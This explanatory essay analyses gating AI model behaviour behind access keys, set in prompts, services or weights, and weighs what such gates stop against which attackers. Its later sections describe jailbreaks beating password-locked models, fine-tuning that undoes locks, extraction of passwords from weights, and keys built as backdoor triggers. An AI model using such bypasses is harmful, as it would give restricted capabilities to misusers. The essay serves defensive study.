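# Gating AI model behaviour behind access keys: what it protects against and what it cannot

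## What does it mean to gate a model's behaviour behind a key?

A gated AI model gives some of its outputs only to users who can prove they are authorised. The gate is any mechanism that enforces this restriction, and the key is whatever proves authorisation: a secret string, a login, a credential for the developer's API (the interface through which other software sends requests to the model), or a file that reconfigures the model itself. Developers gate models because some of a large model's capabilities can help people make either vaccines or weapons. A model that treats every user the same must either refuse that help to legitimate users or also give it to people who would misuse it.

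### One question from two people

A request is dual-use if it can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher asks this because a vaccine has to teach the immune system to recognise those features. Someone who plans to release a virus may ask it too. An open request for help in hiding a virus from the immune system would look harmful at once, but an attacker can break it into a series of mundane questions, and Wybitul counts this question among them.

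A researcher and an attacker can send identical words, and a rule that looks only at the text must give both the same response. It either refuses the researcher (an over-refusal) or answers the attacker (an under-refusal). A company can tune the rule towards the less serious mistake, which depends on how many of the people asking mean harm and how much harm they could do.

People often explain why they are asking. The researcher might add that she works on vaccines at a university, and a model may well respond to that. But the attacker can type the same sentence, and nothing in the chat shows which of them is lying. Models also respond inconsistently to stated purposes. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested them on matched sets of prompts with the same task but different intents, and found that models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across the variants and could switch behaviour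 after a minor paraphrase. Better training might fix the inconsistency, but the model would still be relying on an unverified claim.

The standard safeguard is refusal training, which trains a model to decline certain requests from every user. *SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this shuts out people with the expertise to handle the information, such as a licensed healthcare provider asking about prescription drugs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a softer variant that rewards the model for giving as much help as it safely can and judges the safety of the output instead of the user's intent. This handles borderline requests better than a flat refusal, but a researcher and an attacker still get the same partial answer.

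Refusal training also has a well-known weakness to jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give an output its developer trained or instructed it to withhold. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, describes jailbreaking as the use of prompts designed to bypass safeguards. Jailbreaks work because the model still has the knowledge and has only learned not to offer it. Dual use is a separate problem, because even a model that resisted every jailbreak could still be asked the question about surface proteins, which involves no trick.

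### Who is asking, and what they may have

If the text can't settle the matter, the missing information has to come from outside it. Computer security has long divided that work into authentication and authorisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting that person access to certain information. Logging in authenticates the vaccine researcher. The company authorises her because it has a record of her biosafety certificate and a rule that certificate holders may receive detailed virology answers. Either step can fail alone. The company may identify a user correctly but misjudge what to allow, or it may set the right permissions but mistake somebody else for that user.

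The second failure follows from what authentication proves. In the *Glossary* of digital-identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a person authenticates by proving that they possess and control something bound to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. Anyone who controls that thing passes. Checking that the account holder is the researcher is a separate, usually earlier step that NIST calls identity proofing. Neither step establishes motive. A certificate is evidence of training and employment, but a certified person can still intend harm. The company does gain evidence that is much harder to fake than a claim typed into a chat window.

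Companies rarely want to set permissions for each person, so they group users into roles, such as verified security researchers, and give everyone in a role the same permissions. Databases have long worked this way. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) applies the idea to language models, using formal database permissions to test whether a model can answer when a role allows it and reliably refuse when the role does not.

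The older principle of least privilege limits what a role should allow: a user or program should have only the permissions that the task requires. This reduces the damage from both error and theft, since a thief can reach only what the stolen account could. According to *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026), deployed language models almost never follow this principle. A single endpoint typically serves all users and all requests, so the model has the same virology knowledge available whether it is giving a French lesson or helping with a laboratory protocol. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle by giving each deployment a "capability profile", a list of the kinds of task that the model should be able to do there.

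### Three places for a gate

Rauba and colleagues split the control of a deployed model into three parts: signals about the request, a rule that turns the signals into a permission, and a mechanism that enforces the permission. The split is useful for any gate because designs differ mainly in whether those parts sit in the prompt, in the service around the model, or in the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model computes). The same question about surface proteins is processed differently in each case.

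#### In the prompt

The researcher puts a prompt key, a secret string that the model has learned to recognise, ahead of her question. In the design by Liu and colleagues the string consists of ten random tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), and it goes into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's message. The training data pair each restricted question with a detailed answer and a refusal. When the key is present, training pushes the model towards the detailed answer; when it is absent, towards the refusal. Writing $x$ for the question, $\lambda$ for the key, and $\kappa_{\text{pub}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{priv}}$ for the public and the privileged knowledge, the intended behaviour is

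$$
\text{output} = \begin{cases} f(\lambda, x \mid \kappa_{\text{priv}}, \kappa_{\text{pub}}) & \text{with the key,} \\ f(x \mid \kappa_{\text{pub}}) & \text{without it.} \end{cases}
$$

The attacker, who has no key, sends the same question and gets a refusal.

The formula describes the aim of the training, which the model may not fully achieve. Both kinds of knowledge remain in one set of weights, which processes the attacker's question as well as the researcher's. Inside the model, a learned association between a string and a way of responding both checks the key and enforces the rule. Ordinary software compares a password with a stored record correctly every time, whereas the reliability of a learned association has to be established by testing.

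#### In the service

A service-level gate is a check, made by ordinary software outside the model, that determines which model, filter or module handles a request. The researcher logs in and sends only the question. In Wybitul's proposal, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) places the answer in a high-risk category of virology. The software then checks whether the account has the right certificate, and either delivers the answer or asks the user to complete verification. The attacker's account lacks the certificate, so the same question, word for word, doesn't get the answer.

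Proof of a user's access can be included in the prompt as a key or sent separately by the service. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes a design that allows for both, with separate roles for general, coding and mathematical use. The service can supply the role, or the system can detect it from a key at the start of the prompt. When the service supplies it, nothing a user types in the prompt can change the record of who that user is.

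The software can look up an account exactly, but the classifier that triggers the lookup will sometimes make mistakes. If it classifies a restricted answer as ordinary, the software never checks the account. A company can avoid that risk by sending users with different roles to different models, but it then has to train and run several models. Verified access programmes, through which AI companies give vetted users outputs that they withhold from others, depend on checks outside the model's text.

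#### In the weights

A weight-level gate is a design in which the key changes which parameters are active or how they are arranged ("parameters" is another word for the weights). Roland and colleagues add small modules to a network during its first, general training, one for each restricted field; in their realistic test the fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Virology text always updates the virology module, and it updates the shared parameters only part of the time, so much of the specialised knowledge should collect in the module. Each modified layer then computes

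$$
h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),
$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the layer's input and output, $E_1$ is the core that is always on, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. For the researcher the virology switch is 1. For the attacker it is 0, and the model tries to answer without the module. It may not refuse at all. If the method has worked, it answers like a model that never studied much virology.

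In a hosted product, the service software would naturally still set the switches after a lookup, and the gate in the weights would only enforce those settings. The arrangement also depends on the company keeping the weights file to itself, since anyone with the complete weights could set the switch to 1.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. Their design is for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The public file runs as an ordinary model. The key is a list of swaps that reorders about 5% of the parameters without changing their values, which gives the model extra abilities. The researcher would download the same file as the attacker, then apply a key that she had received separately and the attacker did not have.

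Switching a module off does not guarantee that the user can't get similar behaviour from the parameters that stay on. For example, general biology texts cover a fair amount of the answer to the surface-protein question, so the model might still give part of it. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), which describes another modular design, warns operators against presenting a denial of access as proof that similar behaviour is unavailable. They can properly claim only that the added private part did not run.

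### What an attacker can reach

Whether any of these gates holds depends on the attacker. Security engineers use a threat model to specify who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. Four levels of access cover most cases for gated models.

A query-only attacker can send any text and read the replies, but has no key. Anyone with an ordinary account is in this position, which is enough for any jailbreak that works by wording alone. The threat model of *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* is of this type, since the attacker may send arbitrary prompts but does not control the secret held on the server.

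An attacker who can query the model and has a stolen key can do all that and also pass as the researcher. The gate then works as designed but gives the answer to the attacker.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset, which businesses use to adapt a model to their own documents or style. Where a company offers it as a service, the customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy, and the customer queries the copy without seeing its weights. An attacker can upload examples chosen to undo a restriction. El Feghali and colleagues regard this as a structural weakness of prompt keys, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model can train it to show the locked behaviour without knowing the key. The attacker's success depends heavily on the amount of training. Roland and colleagues test their modules against an attacker with 512 text sequences, about half a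 million tokens, which they say represents a limited adversary. They expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to achieve partial recovery even from a model whose developers had filtered the dangerous material out of its training data.

Having the weights gives an attacker the widest of the four kinds of access. The attacker has downloaded an open-weight model or stolen a closed one, and can inspect, edit and fine-tune it with no company watching. The service-level gate no longer applies, because the attacker runs the model without the company's software. A prompt gate remains only as trained behaviour, which more training can change. A weight-level gate can still block the attacker if its key is not in the file, and El Feghali and colleagues design for this case. Their evidence comes from models of 180 and 650 million parameters, which are too small to test on truly sensitive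 abilities, so they used stand-in tasks such as learning Spanish.

The levels of access can't be ranked simply from weakest to strongest, because a customer who can fine-tune the model may have no key, and a thief with a valid key may be unable to fine-tune it. A gate can therefore work well against one of them and badly against the other.

### Compared with what?

The effect of a gate also depends on the baseline it is compared with. If a company would otherwise refuse the surface-protein question to everyone, and that refusal held, a gate can't reduce misuse. It helps the researcher but creates a new risk from stolen keys and dishonest key holders. If the company would otherwise answer everyone, the gate withholds the answer from people without a key, but honest users then need time and paperwork to get access. A third baseline is a separately trained model for each group of users, which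 Roland and colleagues call the gold standard but consider too expensive at the scale of the largest models.

The same gate can thus seem looser or stricter depending on what it is compared with, and we may learn little about whether it stops one attacker by testing it against another. We therefore need to ask which attackers a gate reduces misuse by, and compared with which alternative.

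## Which attackers does a key stop?

A key stops people who don't have one and won't make the effort to get one. How much misuse this prevents depends on how many attackers are in that group and how much damage the rest can do. Wybitul argues that gating is worth the trouble, at least in fields such as pathogen biology.

### The case for gating

Wybitul's system would refuse a doubtful request by default and let users unlock such answers by passing a check. The company would first sort sensitive knowledge into content categories, each with a subject and a risk level. In his example, basic pathogen biology is low risk and open to everyone, while protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, are moderate risk and require proof of identity. The surface-protein question is in the high-risk category, which requires the biosafety certificate.

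Drawing up the categories would take a lot of expert work. Existing rules mostly classify whole organisms or compounds. Wybitul wants experts to divide work with a dangerous pathogen into separate pieces of knowledge and rate each by how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes. He points to the Chemical Weapons Convention as a sign that this is feasible, because its schedules list precursor chemicals as well as the weapons themselves. He concedes that some harmful projects may divide only into pieces that honest researchers also need, in which case gating those pieces would hinder a good deal of ordinary work.

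Identity verification costs around $2 per user, and it mainly deters misuse and leaves a record for investigators after an incident. A biosafety certificate is also some evidence that the holder can handle dangerous knowledge responsibly.

The system's response would also depend on the classifier's confidence. For a high-confidence match, the system would refuse immediately and prompt the user to get verified. In a borderline case, the model might write the answer while the company logs the exchange in more detail and reviews the text before releasing it. Users who repeatedly break the rules could face tighter restrictions.

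If the gate covers only requests that the model would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing. Wybitul argues that the gate need not make the model less safe either, because the company can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. That condition is hard to meet, as the worked example below shows. If the gate also covers answers that the model now gives without verification, legitimate users have to get verified to keep receiving them.

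Wybitul estimates that a badly calibrated gate requiring verification for every query about pathogens, however innocent, would affect 0.85% of queries. He based this on the second version of the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymised conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The dataset groups conversations by topic and gives each topic's share of the total. Wybitul took the narrowest topics and kept those whose names contained a fragment such as "virus", "genom" or "infect". He dropped any that also contained a misleading fragment, such as "nutri" or "tweet", and added up the remaining shares. A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.

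He compares the 0.85% with the roughly 0.5% of queries wrongly refused by Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters from Anthropic, and concludes that companies would probably accept the extra friction. Being asked to verify is also milder than being wrongly refused, at least for someone who can pass the check.

The estimate could be off in either direction. Search fragments such as "neuro" and "protei" match a lot of biology unrelated to pathogens, but the search misses a question about a virus if the conversation is filed under a topic like homework help. The data also come only from the free and Pro tiers of Claude's chat service, so they leave out laboratories and businesses that use the API. And because the estimate is an average, it doesn't show how unevenly the gate would affect people. A virologist without the right paperwork would encounter it in most of her conversations, while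 most people never would. Wybitul acknowledges that some countries don't offer the relevant certificates and suggests manual approval for researchers there. He also warns that linking real identities to requests risks surveillance and leaks.

Google DeepMind researchers describe a similar arrangement in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). A company that checks permissions only when someone tries to use a dual-use capability can offer the model widely instead of restricting all of it to a small group. The researchers call access control in AI "an emerging area". Wybitul has proposed his framework but has not built it, measured how accurately a classifier sorts answers into his categories, or tested whether verification deters anyone.

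### Six kinds of attacker

Different attackers would have to do different things to get past a gate. In the table below, "stops" means that most attackers of that kind would give up or fail, and "slows" means that a determined one would get through but would have to spend time or money, or risk discovery. The ratings are judgements about a competently run gate on a hosted model, except in the last row, where the attacker has the model itself.

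| Attacker | Effect of the gate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous casual user | Stops | Has no key, and getting one takes more effort than the misuse is worth to them. |
| Skilled jailbreaker | Slows | Needs no key if a disguised request gets past the filter or the trained refusal. |
| Applicant with a false identity | Slows | Must deceive whoever checks applications, and may lose access later. |
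| Key thief | Does not affect | The software treats anyone with a valid key as its owner. |
| Vetted insider | Does not affect | The company has already approved this person for the restricted outputs. |
| Holder of the weights | Does not affect, unless the gate is in the weights | Runs the model without the company's software; a key kept out of the file may still slow them. |

Skilled jailbreakers are a problem for both gates and refusal training, and sometimes persistence is all they need. According to a second-hand account in Drudge Retort's *Government Report*, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got around safeguards on Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and some of the chatbots that refused at first later gave the information. A gate might help a little indirectly, because once honest specialists have another route to the answer, the company can use a stricter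 filter for everyone else.

"Does not affect" applies once the thief or the insider is using the model. A company can still reduce the number of people who get that far by protecting keys and vetting users carefully. It can also keep records, which may help investigators identify an insider afterwards, but a thief's activity will appear under the victim's name.

### A worked example with invented numbers

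The table doesn't show how much harm a gate would prevent overall, because that depends on the mix of attackers. The following example, whose numbers are all invented, shows how the mix matters.

Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts to misuse one capability of a hosted model. Casual users make 900 of them, and each would cause 1 unit of harm if it succeeded. People who set out to get a credential make 80 attempts, and people who already hold one make 20. Each of these 100 attempts would cause 50 units of harm if it succeeded. A quarter of the people who seek a credential get one. Jailbreaks work 10% of the time for anyone without a credential. If the company refuses everyone, credentials don't help, and the 10% rate applies to all 1,000 attempts.

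| Who makes the attempts | Open to all | Gated | Everyone refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 900 casual users | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| 80 credential seekers | 4,000 | 1,300 | 400 |
| 20 credential holders | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| **Expected harm** | **5,900** | **2,390** | **590** |

With the gate in place, 20 of the seekers get a credential and cause 1,000 units of harm. The other 60 try jailbreaks instead, and an expected 6 succeed, adding 300 units for a total of 1,300.

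The gate prevents about 60% of the harm that would occur under open access, but allows about four times as much as refusing everyone would. The extra 1,800 units of harm compared with refusing everyone come entirely from the 40 attempts made with a credential. Each of those causes 50 units of harm under the gate, but would cause only 5 on average if the attacker had to rely on a jailbreak. Whether serving legitimate users justifies the extra harm depends on how much good they do with the capability, which the example leaves out.

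Better filters wouldn't remove this difference. If jailbreaks never worked, refusing everyone would reduce harm to zero, but the gated model would still allow 2,000 units through people with credentials. Stricter verification would help more, but even if no seeker ever passed the check, expected harm would be 1,490, because the 20 existing holders would carry on as before. Wybitul's condition for a gate that doesn't hurt safety is therefore hard to meet in full, because the check would have to keep out dishonest applicants and also identify existing holders who mean harm.

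The numbers are invented, so the next table doubles one assumption at a time to show which ones most affect the result. In the last row, 20 of the 80 seekers become credential holders, so the number of serious attempts stays at 100.

| Assumption doubled | Open to all | Gated | Everyone refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5,900 | 2,390 | 590 |
| Harm of a serious attempt, from 50 to 100 | 10,900 | 4,690 | 1,090 |
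| Seekers who get a credential, from 25% to 50% | 5,900 | 3,290 | 590 |
| Jailbreak success, from 10% to 20% | 5,900 | 2,780 | 1,180 |
| Credential holders, from 20 to 40 | 5,900 | 3,065 | 590 |

The assumed harm of a serious attempt has the largest effect on the gated total, but raising it nearly doubles the other two totals as well. It is therefore useful for judging how dangerous the capability is, but rather little help in choosing a policy. Among the assumptions that change how the policies compare with open access, the success rate of credential seekers has the largest effect. At a 25% success rate, the gate allows 41% of the harm of open access, and at 50% it allows 56%. A company considering a gate would most want to know this success rate, and could try to estimate it by paying testers to apply under false pretences.

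The example gives everyone one try, which may understate the importance of the jailbreak rate. Suppose that serious attackers try ten times and each try has an independent 10% chance of success. About 65% of them would then get through without a credential. Refusing everyone would allow roughly 3,350 units of harm, and the gate would allow roughly 4,040. The extra harm from serving legitimate users would fall from 1,800 units to about 700, because refusals would stop far fewer attackers.

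### Who misuses deployed models?

No public dataset gives the real proportions for an example like this. The best available evidence is the threat reports that AI developers publish about accounts they have banned. These reports cover only the misuse that a developer detected and chose to describe, but they give some idea of who the attackers are and how skilled they need to be.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). The least skilled actors used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average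 and the most skilled about 20, according to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*.

Guru and colleagues also found that the share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify. Still, the weak link between skill and risk score is hard to reconcile with the idea that only experts can do serious damage.

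Individual cases fit the same pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic's 2026 report of the same title states the trend in a heading, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases include a lone activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and an espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations and whose operators included two undergraduates. The group was not unskilled, since one of the students had interned at a security company. But according to Anthropic, sustained campaigns against many victims would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier.

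A gate is worth more as casual attackers become more dangerous, provided they don't try harder to get past it. In the worked example, a casual attempt causes 1 unit of harm. If AI raises that to 5, expected harm becomes 9,500 with open access, 2,750 with a gate and 950 if everyone is refused. The gate then prevents 71% of the harm of open access, up from about 60%.

A lot of misuse involves only tasks that a company wouldn't think to gate. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned Russian accounts connected with influence operations in Latin America. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for their superiors, and AI-generated fake material made up only a minority of the workload. An Iranian operation invented seven authors and used AI to pitch and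 polish articles, and small media outlets published almost a hundred of them. Those are ordinary office tasks, and no company could sensibly require a certificate before a model edits an article. The scam network in Cambodia described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also wanted to make its existing work more efficient and free of errors. Such users belong in none of the three groups in the worked example, because they never encounter a gate on a dangerous capability.

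At the other extreme are people who put real effort into getting access. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes Google's report that underground services resell unauthorised access to powerful models. Anthropic's regional restrictions show how badly a weak check can fail against this group. The company doesn't offer its service in certain countries, which makes location a crude access key, but users get round this by routing their traffic through other countries or buying from resellers.

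One platform described in Anthropic's 2026 report served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. If dishonest applicants to a verified access programme could reapply as easily, they would be much more likely to get in eventually than on any single application.

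More restrictive gates seem to have done better. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic also disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories that were training their own models on Claude's answers. These campaigns all targeted models that anyone could sign up for, and Anthropic observed no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Anthropic is reporting on its own controls and can't count attempts it failed to notice, but this pattern is what one would expect if a small, vetted user base is much harder to infiltrate than one that anyone can join.

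A gate that checks expertise might not have stopped the people in Anthropic's five biology cases, because they were working scientists. The cases include work on a mosquito-borne virus, bird flu, relatives of smallpox, and toxins. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. It was worried about dual-use research linked to military or state institutions, by people who hid who or where they were. One of the grant applications described access to high-containment facilities, and scientists who work there may well hold the biosafety certificates that Wybitul would require for his high-risk category. To exclude them, a gate would have to consider a person's institution and country as well as their training, which would also shut out many honest scientists who work there. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research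 efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

In the two toxin cases, the classifier allowed most of the work. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, but these were researchers studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. The company concludes that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities. The cases support the claim that a classifier can't identify a scientist's intentions from technical text. They are weaker evidence that a programme would be safe, because none of the five cases tested one. The scientists had gained access through resellers or in breach of Anthropic's regional restrictions.

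A gate can also push attackers to other systems. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. The platform that Anthropic banned fell back on a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in its commentary, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, that the most sophisticated actors may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so a developer's data probably understate their activity. In the worked example, some of the 3,510 units of harm that the gate prevents compared with open access would therefore occur through other systems instead.

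How much reappears depends on how good the alternative is. The bird-flu researcher in Anthropic's report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to two of the company's weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than its more capable models could have given.

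## How does a gated model differ from one trained to refuse?

The worked example assumed that jailbreaks succeed as often against a gated model as against one that refuses everyone. That assumption is most open to doubt with a prompt key, because the same network is trained both to refuse the attacker and to answer the researcher. Its training data need to differ from those of an ordinary refusing model only where a restricted question comes with the key.

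| Input | Refusal training prefers | Prompt-key training prefers |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question | An answer | An answer |
| A restricted question | A refusal | A refusal |
| The key and a restricted question | A refusal | A full answer |

### How SudoLM learns the exception

SudoLM (Liu et al., ACL 2025) generates the key by drawing ten random numbers and looking up the token each one stands for in the model's vocabulary. The result is a meaningless string of fragments from several languages. A meaningful phrase might change the sense of the question that follows it, and an outsider might guess it.

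Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of one input and two possible responses, with one response marked as better. If the surface-protein question were in the training set, it would appear once with the key and once without. The two responses would be the same both times, but the one marked as better would change.

Liu and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a common method for teaching models which responses people prefer. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the training, and scores a response $y$ to an input $x$ by how much more probable that response has become since then:

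$$
r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\big].
$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability of the response under the model in training, $p_{\text{old}}$ is its probability under the frozen copy, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. (The full definition has another term, which depends only on $x$ and cancels in the next step.) For a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, the loss is

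$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),
$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training both scores are 0, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It falls as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. For a keyed question, the input $x$ becomes $(\lambda, x)$, with $\lambda$ as the key.

The objective printed in the paper has two parts, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}}$ for restricted questions with the key and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pub}}$ for ordinary questions:

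$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SUDO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pub}}.
$$

Neither part covers a restricted question without the key, although the text of the paper says that the model should prefer a refusal there. Taken literally, the formula would be satisfied by a model that answers everybody. The natural third part would be

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{lock}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{refusal}) - r(x, \text{answer})\big)
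$$

for every restricted $x$ without $\lambda$. The trained models did refuse such questions, so the training data very probably included these pairs. But anyone who rebuilt SudoLM from the printed formula alone might end up with a key and nothing for it to unlock.

The position of the key also matters. Liu and colleagues put it in the system prompt because a model trained with the key in the user's message treated it as part of the question and tried to translate it.

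### How well the exception held

The broader of the two experiments locked all medical knowledge. Liu and colleagues used about 7,320 exchanges from an online forum where patients ask doctors questions, and kept a fifth of them for testing. They added 1,000 questions on other subjects, written by GPT-4, to check that the model still answered those.

They report 99.67% precision and 100% recall with Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Precision is the share of the model's detailed answers that it was allowed to give, so it falls when the model answers a restricted question without the key. Recall is the share of permitted questions that the model answered in detail, so it falls when the model refuses someone it should have helped.

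The other experiment tested a finer distinction using TOFU, a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because no model could have read about these authors, Liu and colleagues first taught the model about all 200, then locked the facts about 20. Llama-3-8B reached 98.88% precision and 95.30% recall.

That precision looks better than it is. The test contained 4,000 permitted questions and only 400 forbidden ones, so a model with no gate at all would have scored 90.91%. For security, we'd rather know how often the model answered a restricted question without the key. The published scores and the mix of questions imply these rates:

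| Model | Medical questions answered without the key | Locked-author questions answered without the key |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.8% | 17% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 11% |

In the author experiment, Llama-3-8B answered roughly 43 of the 400 questions it should have refused and refused about 5% of the questions it should have answered. The experiments' results probably differ because a question about a rash looks nothing like a question about cooking, whereas the 20 locked authors look just like the 180 open ones. Gating dangerous virology would be hard in the same way as the author experiment, since many restricted questions closely resemble permitted ones.

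Neither experiment included deliberately disguised questions. Liu and colleagues' printed medical example comes from a patient whose teeth felt rough after whitening. The results therefore measure how well the model recognises a subject and a key in ordinary use. The only attack they tried was guessing the key, which never worked.

The gate did little damage to the model's other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the medical version of Llama-3-8B scored 63.9, compared with 65.2 for the original. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its score without the key fell from 83.1 to 82.1. A model that Liu and colleagues trained on the same data with no gate scored 64.3 and 82.6, so most of the loss came from the medical training.

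SudoLM has one key and two levels of access, but a company would probably want separate roles for users such as virologists and security researchers. In *LOCKET*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) found that locks of this kind can interfere with each other. They trained a mathematical model to refuse mathematics without a password, and its accuracy on locked problems fell from 40% to zero. When they also locked database queries, its accuracy on the locked mathematics rose back to 35%. They think that training on one refusal made the model forget the other. They had little reason to tune this model because it was a baseline for their own competing design. Still, a developer would at least have to retest every old lock after adding a new one.

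### What an attacker without the key faces

A gated model is trained to refuse users without the key in much the same way as any other model is trained to refuse, and the knowledge is still in its weights. So we should expect jailbreaks to work on it.

He and colleagues tested this on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each locked model would refuse one kind of task (mathematics, database queries, summarising or general knowledge) unless the password was present. Simple tricks, such as claiming that the world was about to end, didn't get past the locks, but more sophisticated jailbreaks did. Four published methods got something other than a refusal in 12% to 97% of attempts, depending on the method, the model and the task. The most effective method succeeded at least 68% of the time in every case.

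These rates probably overstate what an ordinary user could achieve. He and colleagues counted any reply without a phrase like "sorry" or "I cannot" as a success, even if the answer was wrong. They also let the attacks adapt to the target model, as if the attacker had a private copy. Still, the attacks needed no key, and a lock that fails two times in three gives little protection against someone who can use such methods.

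The experiment by He et al. doesn't show whether the key makes refusal weaker. It compared the password models with the researchers' own design, which has no password and attaches refusal modules to the model according to who has logged in. Attacks on that design succeeded at most 5% of the time, but the modules had also been trained against simulated attacks, which could account for the whole difference. A fair test would give two models the same refusal training and teach only one of them a key. Until someone runs that test, it seems reasonable to assume equal jailbreak rates.

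Even if jailbreaks succeed equally often against both models, a successful one might get better answers from the gated model. Prompt-key training rewards detailed answers to restricted questions when the key is present, while ordinary refusal training never does. In SudoLM's medical experiment, training improved the answers the model was supposed to withhold from users without the key. Llama-3-8B's score for answer quality, as graded by GPT-4, rose from 81.2 before training to 92.5 with the key. A jailbreak might not recover all of that improvement, since the model learned to give its best answers after the key. A developer could also avoid the problem by training on answers no better than those the model already gives.

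### A secret and a trigger

The most obvious difference is that a gated model has a secret key worth stealing, while a refusal-trained model has no string designed to unlock it. The nearest equivalent is a jailbreak that works on every question, and a developer who discovers one can train the model to resist it. The developer can't train a gated model to resist a stolen key, because honest users need the same key to keep working. SudoLM's key is also fixed during training, which makes a leak harder to repair.

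Awkwardly, the key is also based on a technique that attackers use, the backdoor. In machine learning, a backdoor is a trained association between a trigger in the input and some behaviour that the model otherwise doesn't show. Typically an attacker plants it by slipping doctored examples into the training data without the developer's knowledge. Liu and colleagues say that their key is "designed as a backdoor trigger". They cite other benign uses of backdoors, such as planting a hidden signature in a model so that its owner can prove that someone copied it.

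Here the developer plants the trigger and tells authorised users about it, which removes the deceit. The mechanism is otherwise much the same, and so are some of its problems. Ordinary testing won't reveal what the trigger does, because a tester without it sees only the locked behaviour. An outside auditor would therefore need the key and some assurance that there isn't a second one. He and colleagues also warn that people can extract passwords from a model's weights.

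Later designs also train a model to distinguish between users, but change what it looks for. In *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), the system adds a subtle user-dependent signal to each query, so the user has no key to type. The paper reports better resistance to prompt-based jailbreaks and recommends the method as an extra layer on top of existing safeguards. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out a structured check of the user's permissions before it answers or acts. A reviewer can at least read that check, whereas SudoLM's check leaves no trace except the response.

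### How little training opens a lock

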